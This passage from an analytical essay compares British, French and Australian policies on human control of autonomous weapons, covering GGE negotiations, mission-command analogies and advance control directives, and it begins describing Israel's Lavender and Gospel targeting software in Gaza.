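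Much like the American directive, this rule applies to weapons according to what they do, so it covers Brimstone and would cover a British Harpy. It is weaker than a ban, because it requires only that people be involved in a way that suits the circumstances. In September 2022 the government was still working out what that meant. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) reproduces an answer from Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, who said officials were exploring "further elaboration of the concept".

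According to Computer Weekly, the ministry still says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon". Given the 2022 policy, that now seems to mean a weapon that attacks without context-appropriate human involvement. The promise therefore covers more weapons than it did in 2017, but how strict it is depends on what counts as "appropriate". Critics raise the same problem with the American standard.

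The current rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The ministry issued version 1.1 in November 2024 and promised to review it at least every two years, so a new edition is due about now.

JSP 936 keeps most of the old definition but drops the requirement that an autonomous system understand its goal. The system must now be "capable of acting on high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". It still works towards a desired state, and its individual actions may still be unpredictable. The change spares officials an argument about whether software that acts on a written goal understands it. It also broadens the definition, perhaps enough to include a drone that is told to keep rocket launchers off a stretch of road and plans its own search. Systems that only carry out pre-programmed actions still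 count as automated, which leaves the Harpy's classification uncertain.

The rules in JSP 936 apply to military AI at any level of autonomy, so the label matters less than before. They also cover decision-support software, which mostly falls outside the American directive, including programs that develop courses of action or allocate tasks between crewed and uncrewed units. Where software advises an operator, project teams should identify other sources of the same information so that they can see how much the software influences the decision. This is a sensible response to automation bias, but it is not mandatory, because JSP 936 uses "should" for good practice and "must" for obligations.

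The UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control", a phrase that American diplomats reject. People exercise this control through context-appropriate involvement, and the ministry wants it to cover both the operation and the effects of an autonomous system. The phrase comes from the organisation Article 36, but the ministry did not adopt the organisation's tests. JSP 936 does not tie meaningful control to a positive human act at the start of each attack, and it does not list acceptable or unacceptable systems. A system's compliance depends on how it performs its task, and the ministry expects that developers could modify almost any concept to give people meaningful control of it.

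The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that much of this is unfinished. In its cover note, it describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state". If teams cannot yet meet a requirement, it tells them to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The people responsible for the risk judge whether the evidence for a system is good enough. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee the work, and the ministry published a report from these officers, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

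Britain is funding autonomous systems faster than it is completing the paperwork for them. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) puts planned British spending on these systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. In August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces deploy AI. Outsiders can read the requirements in JSP 936 but have little way of knowing which projects meet them and which have only a plan to do so.

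Official descriptions of targeting software give people the central role. In a hypothetical case from the UK Parliament's research office, POST, a warship detects drones approaching an island base and destroys some of them. Digital systems send data about the others to a nearby headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. Bode's air defence crews were also formally deciders, but whether people in that role have control would depend on how long they have to decide and what they can see besides the software's assessment.

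### Measures of control

At the GGE's session of 31 August to 4 September 2026, the British delegation explained more fully what it means by control. The chair had proposed changing "human judgment and control" in the draft to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer qualified "control". Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are "only one facet of the broader set of controls" that compliance with the law may require, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

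In the British account, a person with legal duties first judges an attack's likely effects and whether the law permits them. That person's judgment is then carried out through measures of control, which can apply to people, to the weapon, or to the manner and environment of its use. At the river, the commander might judge that only the enemy will be near the crossing before dawn. The measures would then include the target profile and timer in the munition, an order about who may launch it, and the choice of a stretch of bank with no houses.

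Britain tied this to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take precautions, including weighing expected harm against anticipated military advantage. A timer helps an attacker comply with the law only once somebody has judged that an attack within those twenty minutes would be lawful. The British delegate also warned that focusing on one moment in a weapon's life would overlook controls that people put in place much earlier.

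This is a realistic picture of how armies restrain weapons, and it found some support at the talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, agreed that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Japan backed the British proposal to write the link between judgment and measures of control into the text.

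Pakistan's delegate, speaking later the same afternoon, saw no reason to drop "human". He argued that people limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". He feared that if a text mentions control without saying whose, somebody may read it as allowing a machine to control itself. He also feared that a commander's finding that an attack would be lawful could replace control, so that a careful commander would have met the standard whatever the weapon could do afterwards.

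Norway's delegate accepted that a judgment made before activation is sometimes enough, but argued that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess when circumstances change, and that they must be able to apply the new judgment to the weapon. Singapore had already objected to similar wording from Ireland, arguing that a crew facing incoming missiles has only seconds and cannot intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that it was asking only for the means to act on a judgment whenever the law requires one, not for constant control.

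Norway's argument seems stronger. Britain relied on the part of Article 57 that deals with forecasts, but the same article contains the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. That duty can require a new judgment after launch, which measures fixed beforehand cannot carry out. Britain could meet this objection by counting a recall link or a very short flight among the necessary measures, but its statement did not commit it to either.

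The chair circulated a draft with revised wording on the Thursday, a day before the session closed. According to that day's United Nations transcript, Britain called the draft clearer and more concise and said that lawyers and engineers would now have to discuss its principles elsewhere.

### France's two categories

France treats fully autonomous weapons as a separate class. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve official definitions, and France's, from 2016, is among the most demanding, along with China's. Under the French definition, a lethal autonomous weapon would have "absolutely no link (communication or control)" with the military chain of command. It would move through its surroundings, adapt to them, and aim and fire without any human validation. It would most likely also teach itself, so it might choose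 targets by criteria its programmers did not give it. France added that such weapons did not exist.

A weapon with even one working radio link to a commander would fall outside this category. A 2020 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, also concluded that a fully autonomous lethal weapon was of no operational interest to the French forces. The same report expected more autonomous weapons to appear soon. France therefore gave up little by renouncing fully autonomous weapons, and the difficult decisions concerned weapons with a good deal of autonomy and some remaining connection to a commander.

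France's defence ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense), which reports to the defence minister, dealt mainly with those weapons in its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, delivered on 29 April 2021. The official English version, *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems*, calls them partially autonomous lethal weapon systems. One committee member explained in War on the Rocks, an American defence site, that these could be ethically acceptable under certain conditions, while fully autonomous weapons could not.

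The committee based the line between full and partial autonomy on a weapon's operating rules instead of its radio link. A weapon is fully autonomous if its makers have programmed it to change its own operating rules beyond the framework that people first set, and to compute a decision to act without a commander having assessed the situation. A partially autonomous weapon may identify, classify, intercept and engage targets by itself, but only after a commander has assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks within a limited space and time. It cannot take any lethal initiative that would alter its field of operation.

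This is a better test than the one from 2016. A munition that loses its link to jamming is still permitted if it keeps to its assigned area and targets, while one with a perfect video feed is forbidden if its software can decide to start attacking a new kind of target. The committee also requires technical or organisational safeguards to keep the weapon within its limits and prevent commanders from giving up their role, so that the distinction does not rest on users' good behaviour.

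### The argument from the chain of command

The ethics committee gave four reasons for refusing fully autonomous weapons. They would break the chain of command. They would violate a French constitutional principle that the authorities must be able to dispose freely of the armed forces. They would offer no assurance of compliance with the law of war, and they would go against military ethics, in particular honour, dignity, humanity and the controlled use of force. The committee therefore wanted France to refuse to use, make or export them.

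The first two reasons are connected. In France the elected authorities decide on the use of force, and officers at each level of command assess the situation, give orders to carry out that decision, and report back up. The committee named assessment and reporting as the two prerogatives that a commander may never abandon. A weapon that rewrites its own framework acts on rules that nobody in this chain chose, in a situation that nobody in it assessed, so the government no longer has that part of its armed force at its disposal.

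Soldiers also depart from their orders, and under mission command they have a duty to do so when events have made the plan obsolete. However, a lieutenant who changes the plan remains in the chain of command. She holds authority from her superiors, must report what she did and can be tried for it. A munition that changes the plan has no rank and cannot be tried, so the French position lets machines have an aim and limits but reserves disciplined initiative for people.

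The committee's own premises raise a harder objection. It insisted that no machine sets its own rules, because humans write its programs, including any rule that lets it set other rules aside. If so, there is always a human author, and an officer who knowingly launched a self-modifying weapon can answer for launching it, as American doctrine would have it. But the officer lacks a reasonable idea of what the weapon will do. The argument from the chain of command then becomes largely an argument about foresight, which Boulanin and colleagues also treat as a condition of lawful use. Its one remaining distinct point is that company engineers, who are outside the chain of command, should not decide how far a weapon may stray from its orders.

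For each mission, the committee would have commanders set a framework consisting of an objective, limits of time and space, other constraints and rules of engagement. Its recommendations then reserve several changes to the human chain of command:

- Only the chain of command may change the objectives of a mission under way, or cancel the mission.
- It must explicitly approve any new framework for using the weapon, however urgent the situation.
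- It must approve any task that one partially autonomous weapon passes to another if the task goes beyond the original framework.

A commander may change the mission but may not, on his own authority, change the conditions for which engineers and testers have qualified the weapon. Changing those conditions requires a separate technical and operational process, similar to the new senior review that the Pentagon requires when a weapon's environment or targets change substantially.

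The rule about cancelling causes a problem if read literally. A French munition that detects a school bus beside its target can presumably hold its fire, because the rules of engagement in its framework would require it to, and holding fire isn't the same as cancelling the mission. But if the mission no longer has any purpose, the munition must wait for a human to cancel it, which nobody can do while the link is down. The committee recommended emergency deactivation mechanisms only where appropriate, so a weapon that nobody can recall seems to remain possible.

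The committee asked the ministry to define when a weapon may learn during a mission and use the results to compute new tasks, rather than forbidding such learning. It also supported research into full autonomy so that France could defend itself if a hostile state or a terrorist group used fully autonomous weapons, a possibility it thought "not improbable". It admitted that commanders might overuse the weapons it would permit, because these put fewer of their own soldiers in danger.

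### The French position in 2025 and 2026

In its submission to the United Nations, France (2024) proposed international rules based on the distinction, favouring a "two-tier approach" that treats fully and partially autonomous weapons separately. Fully autonomous weapons operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", while the military command can assign tasks to partially autonomous ones. Like the 2016 definition, the submission describes full autonomy by its separation from people. This is harder to apply to an actual machine than the committee's test of whether software can leave its framework.

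The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (January 2025) covers AI more widely than the committee's 2021 opinion on weapons. It has nine principles and twelve guidelines, and begins from the principle that France will use armed force only in compliance with international law. In 2021 the committee had deliberately left decision-support software for later because it considered the ethical problems separable from those of weapons. As a result, the 2021 opinion does not address the case of a commander who assesses the situation by reading a summary written by software.

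By September 2026 France's view of control was close to Britain's. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC listed France among the states that had argued that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Japan agreed with France that people must judge case by case what compliance requires. The day before the session closed, France said it could live with the revised draft, stressing that the text was not a treaty and that states could refine parts of it later.

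### Where the two approaches part

Both approaches would allow most of what armies now use. A Harpy-like munition that attacks only radars, within an area and period that a commander has chosen, is partially autonomous under the French test. Britain could accept it too, if officials were satisfied that the parameters gave people meaningful control.

The United Kingdom and France differ over a munition that is sent to attack tanks and teaches itself during the mission to attack fuel trucks as well. Under the limit set by the French committee, France would have to refuse it unless a human approved the new targets first. The British rules acknowledge that an autonomous system may learn to change its own actions, but do not automatically ban such a system. British officials would have to judge whether control was still meaningful, and might well refuse the munition.

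The old British definition gives odd results when compared with the French one. Suppose a commander tells a machine to keep enemy ships out of a strait until Friday and leaves it to choose among decoys, jamming and missiles. If the machine truly understood the order, it would have been autonomous under the 2017 doctrine, but the French committee would call it partially autonomous as long as it kept to its framework. The fuel-truck munition would be fully autonomous under the French definition because it goes beyond its limits, but not autonomous under the British one because it understands nothing.

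A recent case shows how much the French line permits. Cole and Wilkinson report that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. If a commander had assessed the situation first and the drone kept to the targets and area its operators had set, it would be only partially autonomous under the committee's test. The legal case against its users would rest on distinction and precautions, and how the drone was classified would add little.

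The width of the framework therefore matters more than either state's label. The French committee requires every mission to have limits in time and space but sets no maximum for either, and Britain asks that human involvement suit the context. A commander who sent a munition to fly over an inhabited valley for nine hours could claim to have met both requirements.

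## Australia: proposals to extend mission command to machines

Several Australian writers treat a weapon as something like a subordinate when they consider how much a commander may leave to it. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept Robotics* (2021) proposes moving from a few large, expensive platforms to many small, cheap ones, and calls it critical to define how commanders will command and control them. The question matters in practice for Australia because a small force with thousands of uncrewed vehicles could hardly give each one an operator.

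### The machine as a subordinate

A battalion commander who sends a platoon across a river cannot approve each shot. She tells the platoon leader what she wants and why, sets boundaries and rules of engagement, accepts that he will make some mistakes, and answers to her own superiors for the result. The argument for extending mission command to machines is that she could launch an autonomous munition on the same terms, so armies could use the theory of control they already apply to people they cannot watch instead of inventing a new one.

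In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson compare a Marine platoon with a self-driving car. Cherry was a lieutenant colonel in the U.S. Marine Corps and Johnson was one in the U.S. Army. They write that a platoon chooses how to carry out its mission but must obey the law of war, its rules of engagement and its standing orders. A self-driving car also finds its own way, within geographic limits and with safety mechanisms that hand control back to a person. They conclude that existing law and responsible state policy give commanders enough control over autonomous weapons. The comparison is fair but thin, because it shows only that platoons and cars both operate within rules, which is also true of simple devices such as thermostats.

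Mark McCallum goes further into the doctrine in *Autonomous Systems, Auftragstaktik, and Governance* (2019), an essay in The Forge, a site run by Australia's defence department. He argues that autonomous systems will have to fit into mission command because the Australian Defence Force fights that way, and that mission command depends on trust. Following the researchers Fulmer and Gelfand, he defines trust as expecting someone to be reliable and accepting vulnerability if they are not.

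In McCallum's view, armies build this trust through governance. Somebody checks that procedures follow higher instructions, that people follow the procedures, and that the results are as intended. A general can accept personal liability for events she never saw because she has confidence in those checks.

McCallum's model for machines is military aviation, where engineers certify the aircraft and a separate organisation qualifies and retests the crew. Software that learns fits both processes because people build it like an aircraft and train it like a pilot. He therefore wants new offices with the power to approve the data used to train and test it. These offices might also license a system for particular missions and retest it as it learns or its surroundings change.

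McCallum credits *Auftragstaktik* with Germany's victories in the Second World War, but Hill and Niemi, among others, dispute this account. His argument doesn't rely on it, only on the claim that trust between soldiers depends on checks as well as comradeship. He is less sure that checks alone would be enough for people to trust a machine. He suspects that people who let software pick a film may still want human comrades when their lives or legal liability are at stake.

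### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes a procedure for commanding machines that are hard to supervise in real time. Automated cyber defences act too fast for anyone to follow, watching an undersea vehicle cross an ocean at a few knots is so dull that attention drifts, and a swarm has too many members for one person to supervise. In each case, a human formally overseeing the machine contributes little. Devitt asks whether commanders could instead do their thinking beforehand and authorise the machine's later actions in writing.

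Devitt borrows the idea from medicine. In an advance care directive, patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Her "advance control directive" would govern a machine during a stated period when nobody can reach it. The milder examples include robots that search a collapsed tunnel for miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Devitt argues that if a state considers an autonomous weapon justified, a directive should set out why. She does not argue that any particular weapon is acceptable.

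The process would run roughly as follows:

1. The commander meets with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and operational experts to work through the situations the machine may encounter. They slow fast engagements down in simulation and speed slow ones up, so that people can judge each decision at a human pace.
2. The team turns the results into decision options, conditions that trigger them, and sequences of action.
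3. The commander writes these into the directive, together with the missions, terrain and weather it covers, her goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and the safety procedures. The directive separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that she has authorised.
4. She signs it. Devitt suggests that the commander above her must understand every directive at lower levels, at least in summary, and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.
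5. Once out of contact, the machine compares its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and acts accordingly, allowing for changes such as an unexpected loss of fuel.
6. When the link returns, the commander receives a record of what it did, and planners use that record to improve the next directive.

A directive for the munitions at the river might authorise attacks on armoured vehicles between the bridge and the next bend from 2 to 4 a.m., and forbid any attack if the sensors detect people on foot near the target. The staff could spend days debating those terms beforehand, which they could not do during the attack.

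Devitt gives no explicit rule for when the authorisation lapses, but the directive covers a fixed period without contact, so it presumably expires when that period ends. She also applies the medical principle that misleading or incomplete information undermines the validity of a patient's directive. On this view, a commander whose staff disclosed only part of the truth has not acted freely enough to be morally responsible for the attack. But a munition in flight cannot detect that an intelligence officer left something out of a briefing, so this condition mainly helps investigators after an attack.

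Patients can change their minds while they are still able to decide. A commander who learns that refugees are heading for the crossing can change hers too, but she may have no way to send the munition new instructions. Devitt expects the machine to register differences between its sensor data and the baseline in the directive, but doesn't specify how large a difference would end its authority. Adding such a threshold would be an obvious improvement and would go some way towards meeting Norway's demand in Geneva that people be able to act on a new judgment, though only for changes the sensors can detect.

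Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter in medicine, because clinical conditions change quickly and the conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough. The directives have still helped some people, including dementia patients and elderly New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. She argues that machines are easier to plan for, because planners can restrict them to a few functions and a machine cannot change its mind or depart from what the directive authorises.

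Restricting the functions helps, but having a machine follow directives exactly does not. By Devitt's own account, medical directives fail because circumstances change, and a machine that perfectly carries out an outdated directive makes that failure more certain. A commander also faces an enemy looking for situations the planners missed.

"Consent" is also a slightly misleading word here, because patients consent to what happens to their own bodies, whereas a commander authorises force against people who have not agreed to it. Devitt considers the related objection that the commander is not personally in danger, and answers that the commander still risks legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in a wrong. Those risks may well encourage care, but they do not entitle the commander to consent for a family driving past the bridge. A directive is a very detailed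 order, and whether it is lawful depends on IHL.

It is also an odd kind of mission command, closer to detailed command. Devitt cites Goose Green, a Falklands War battle in which a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster, as a warning that commanders and machines must adapt. But she expects orders for machines to be far more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorised paths. Whoever writes the directive must therefore make, in advance, the decisions that a mission order would leave to a lieutenant. Devitt thinks the ideal officer to write it is patient, good at probability and able to endure long hours of simulation, with less need of courage under fire.

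### The system of control

Australia has not committed to Devitt's proposal. Its official position comes from a working paper it gave the GGE in 2019, which describes a "system of control" over any military use of force. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses a rifle as an example. Before a soldier fires, a government has chosen to buy the weapon, testers have checked that it performs as expected and meets legal standards, instructors have trained the soldier to use it, and commanders have set rules for when to shoot. Together, these decisions make up human control over the shot.

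The system has nine stages, starting with strategic direction from the government and continuing through testing, legal review, rules of engagement and targeting directives. After-action evaluation then feeds back into all the others. On this view, nobody has to intervene at the moment of attack. Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, writes that with suitable design and deployment controls, an autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human involvement after the decision to deploy it. Programmers could also prevent it from striking where nobody could properly assess proportionality. The "measures of control" that Britain described in Geneva in September 2026 are much the same.

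Sanders thinks the system is useful but unfinished. It mostly describes how a modern military already acquires weapons and authorises force, so officials can easily comply with it, perhaps only on paper. It does not specify how accurate a weapon must be to be lawful, or which legal judgments a machine must never make. Because the system has nine stages, each office may also assume that another has dealt with the legal questions.

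The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) addresses that last problem. One identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for an AI system at every stage of its life. Accountable Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command but remain accountable, and they must document each handover. They must also record and accept the system's risks and choose a suitable "control model", ranging from direct supervision to machines teamed with other machines.

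Official policy therefore matches the delegation argument in having people set limits, accept risks and answer for results. But the policy lets officials pass authority only to other officials, and it mentions neither mission command nor advance directives. The Accountable Officer need not be the commander who launches the weapon. The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

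Australia's plans for mission command concern people. Under the Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force*, commanders would direct what to achieve and "controllers" would be free to decide how. The concept defines command as an authority that a military member exercises through rank or appointment, so a machine could not be a commander.

At least one Australian officer finds the result too vague to use. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, complains that published doctrine still sets no standard for commanders who act on AI recommendations. It gives a hypothetical case in which an officer has ninety seconds to authorise a strike on a target that an ally's model has proposed with a confidence score of 0.94. The lawyer has thirty seconds to advise, and the officer has to ask whether the ally's legal standard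 or Australia's applies. The article suggests that units write their own drills until doctrine sets a standard. In one drill, the operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before deciding.

### Testing the analogy

Competence transfers to machines most easily. Testers can run a munition through thousands of trials and measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, which gives commanders more evidence than most have about their lieutenants. However, the results hold only for conditions like those of the test. Devitt describes a ground vehicle whose software is 95 percent confident that it sees an enemy truck. This figure measures how well the image fits what the software learned, but the enemy may have put out cardboard wheels to fool it, or fog may be making every vehicle look like a truck. Lieutenants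 also make mistakes in fog, but they usually know when fog is affecting what they see.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence* argues that trust is harder because mission command requires it in both directions. An AI system would have to judge the reliability and weaknesses of its human teammates, as they judge its own. That seems more than a munition needs. Human subordinates have to trust a superior partly because she could punish them for an honest mistake or waste their lives, and neither concern applies to a munition. The paper is more convincing when it argues that people's trust must match the machine's reliability, because too much trust is as dangerous as too little.

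McCallum's checks may not produce the right amount of trust. *AI and the Australian Army*, published as *Evolving towards military innovation*, found that officers' attitudes to automation were rooted in their shared experience of existing digitisation programmes. If so, their trust may depend less on a certificate than on how well the last system worked.

For shared understanding, the research centre wants an AI system to interpret a superior's intent and explain its own intent to others, both quickly enough to be useful. The centre doubted that software could do this, but it was judging the language software of some years ago. Today's language models can restate an order, suggest its purpose and point out gaps. It is still uncertain whether a good restatement would determine what a weapon does when events depart from the plan.

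In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) are optimistic that a soldier could give a swarm an objective, a purpose, limits and preferences if the soldier and the algorithm share enough reference points. The software could then estimate how likely the mission is to succeed. This estimate would partly serve the same purpose as the plan that Sherman sent back to Grant.

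To illustrate how officers may one day command AI, Devitt describes how a design lead at *Cosmopolitan* gave the image generator DALL-E hundreds of phrases before getting a suitable astronaut for the cover. The example is less reassuring than she intends, because an officer may not be able to discard a machine's failed attempts as a magazine can.

Critics object that existing weapons, including the munition at the river, follow parameters without understanding their purpose. The best reply is that many tasks don't require a subordinate to understand the purpose. If only enemy armour can be in a closed valley for the next twenty minutes, the commander has already made the necessary judgement, and the mission parameters are enough. This reply works well for narrow tasks such as shooting down missiles at sea. But it is an argument for tight limits, and mission command was meant for long, confused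 operations where nobody can set such limits in advance.

The analogy between machines and human subordinates fails on initiative by design. Almost nobody in this debate wants a weapon to take the kind of initiative that von Kleist's junior leaders took in the Ardennes. The Pentagon's directive and the French ethics committee both bar weapons from departing from a plan when circumstances have made it obsolete, and Devitt counts a machine's inability to deviate as an advantage. A munition may choose among the routes or targets it has been given, but this is initiative only in a weak sense.

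Machines make it easier for commanders to accept some risks. Devitt notes that a commander who might not send a soldier close to the enemy for pictures may send a small drone and accept its loss. But the danger of a mistaken attack falls largely on civilians, who gain nothing from the faster tempo. A hundred munitions running the same software may also all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas the mistakes of a hundred lieutenants will vary.

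### Refusal and punishment

Soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders. Devitt's assurance that a machine cannot depart from what its directive authorises therefore seems much less reassuring, because the weapon has no means of refusing a criminal order.

Australian researchers have proposed a partial substitute called "minimally-just autonomy". According to the article in The Cove, a weapon would have to learn to avoid protected objects and recognise signals of surrender. Such a weapon might not fire on a field hospital even if its operator had deliberately targeted it. This safeguard would be useful, but it would catch only the violations that engineers had anticipated. A commander could also order someone to remove it, but would have to persuade or replace a soldier who refused to attack.

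Defenders of the analogy can answer that several people are still involved between the order and the launch, and any of them can refuse. The Cove article ends by reminding fellow officers that they "can say no". But autonomy reduces the number of people who could refuse, so a massacre that once needed a hundred willing soldiers might need one officer and a technician. This is a strong objection to letting a single person release a large swarm over a town, though a weak one to a gun that shoots down rockets. One of the drills in The Cove would require a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected harm, and the same rule would make sense for launching autonomous weapons.

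Nobody can punish a machine either. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* reports that the Australian Human Rights Commission warned a parliamentary subcommittee of a "responsibility vacuum". A court could look to programmers, manufacturers, commanders or politicians, and might hold none of them liable. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, accepted that perhaps no individual would have the intent that a crime requires, but argued that the state would still be responsible for a system it had chosen to use.

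The subcommittee agreed with Liivoja. His answer ensures that some legal person is responsible, but it doesn't replace the officer mission command relies on, who expects to be held personally responsible for what she started.

### Control as responsible command

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a U.S. Army lawyer, tries to preserve that expectation. Miller starts from the existing rule that commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. This rule does not require commanders to control every shot. Miller proposes defining meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to carry out this duty. The weapon's design would have to let commanders understand its abilities and explain them to their forces, restrict at least where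 and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected.

He considers a hypothetical anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for targets slightly more often than a human would. The commander could release it on stretches of road far from any town, when there is little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep people out. Closer to a town, she might need to add no-fire areas around hospitals and religious buildings. If the weapon still couldn't reliably distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles, she would need human supervision. Because the enemy may jam the link, she would also have to instruct the weapon beforehand whether to keep attacking if it loses contact.

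This answers the American complaint that a control standard would require the same human role everywhere, and it sets a minimum, which "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not. That minimum is low, however, because Miller sets no general limit on the area or duration. Both depend on the commander's assessment of what the law allows in the circumstances.

Miller acknowledges that the proposal also has a gap, since a commander is not liable if her weapon does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller compares this to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray, and argues that the commander can use this excuse only once. Afterwards she must have the incident investigated, and she may be criminally liable if she carries on as before.

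That answer works well for a fault that recurs, but less well for software that changes, because each update could bring a new "first time" and nobody would be accountable for the people killed then. Investigators must also be able to find a cause, and Miller thought in 2021 that the complexity of AI made this difficult or even impossible. He expected that commanders would have to severely restrict such weapons or stop using them unless people could examine the software.

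Another problem is that command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates, and a munition cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal. Miller's definition does not depend on criminal liability, since a state can adopt "what a responsible commander would need" as a test for designers and legal reviewers whatever the criminal courts decide.

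### Control from above

AI may also lead senior commanders to make more of the decisions themselves. Grant let Sherman choose his own route partly because Grant was in Virginia and could not observe events in Georgia. A general with live video from every drone, and software that drafts orders for every platoon, might well be tempted to choose the routes herself. Software can also remove much of the delay that the Marine Corps criticised in detailed command. This would be the upward shift that Hill and Niemi predicted.

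Jensen, who holds a chair at the Marine Corps University, and Kwon, a major general in the U.S. Army, argue that AI will add to mission command rather than replace it. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 with robotic vehicles and loitering drones. Software suggests where to engage the enemy and which targets matter most, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions and issue quick orders of their own. They say the Army returned to mission command after 2012 because centralised control in Iraq and Afghanistan could not keep pace with events. They see poor preparation as the main danger, and want every soldier to learn how AI uses data and how an enemy could manipulate it.

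Parts of their programme could equally help a general who wants to centralise command. They want the Army to collect data on how leaders make decisions, and to move data from the front line across the theatre and back to safe rear areas. They note that the Army is shifting its main focus from the brigade to the larger division. A division headquarters that can see what each platoon leader decided, and what the software recommended instead, has the information it needs to overrule them. Whether it would do so depends on how strong the Army's habit of leaving decisions to subordinates is, and General Townsend's admission about soldiers' doubts suggests that it is not strong.

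Jamming gives armies a reason to resist the temptation to control units from headquarters, because a platoon leader who has always waited for orders will have had little practice at deciding alone when the link fails. The direction in which information travels may also matter. In the Australian Army Journal's *Volume 21 Number 2*, Jack Watling uses Ukraine's armed forces as his model and emphasises connecting units laterally instead of vertically. Neighbouring units that share what they see can act on it without first sending everything through higher command.

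Jensen and Kwon's company is fictional, and they report no experiment or wargame supporting their case. Devitt describes a tool, presented by Tryhorn and colleagues in 2021, that adds "fog" to a computer wargame by distorting sensor bearings, dropping data packets and delaying messages. Subordinates who receive late or false data may then carry out orders that no longer match the commander's intent. The tool still needed development before anyone could validate it, and it was not built to compare ways of commanding. A direct test of Jensen and Kwon's case would run the same battle twice, once with a division headquarters directing every platoon and once with the platoon leaders deciding, and then repeat both with the links jammed.

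## Israel: human approval of targets proposed by AI

Israel's bombing of Gaza from October 2023 is a test case for human oversight at the last step before an attack, where many people would most want a human. Decision-support software helped to find people and buildings to target, and an officer had to approve each target before an aircraft struck it. How much judgment those officers exercised is disputed, and most of the evidence is anonymous testimony.

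Much of the evidence comes from two investigations. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news website, and its partner Local Call published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Nearly nine months later, The New York Times published *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Over 25 of them had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

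### From surveillance data to a list of names

One system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), compared phone conversations, satellite images, phone signals and other data to find buildings and other structures that militants might be using.

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender, which dealt with people, drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas, which led the 7 October attack on Israel, or of its ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned the characteristics that known members shared, then looked for them in everybody else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics that a machine of this kind could use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few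 months.

Someone has to choose a cut-off score before the software can list people as targets. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 people, but that the number kept changing with the cut-off. Officers lowered the cut-off on days when they didn't have enough targets, and the software then sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers. The figure of 37,000 is therefore the number of people marked at one cut-off, not the number Israel attacked.

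The training data may have added to the problem. A source who had worked with the data scientists said they included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry in the data, though he did not consider these employees militants. If so, the software learned to treat some ordinary civilian communication as suspicious.

Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, tracked the marked people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home.

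### The twenty-second check

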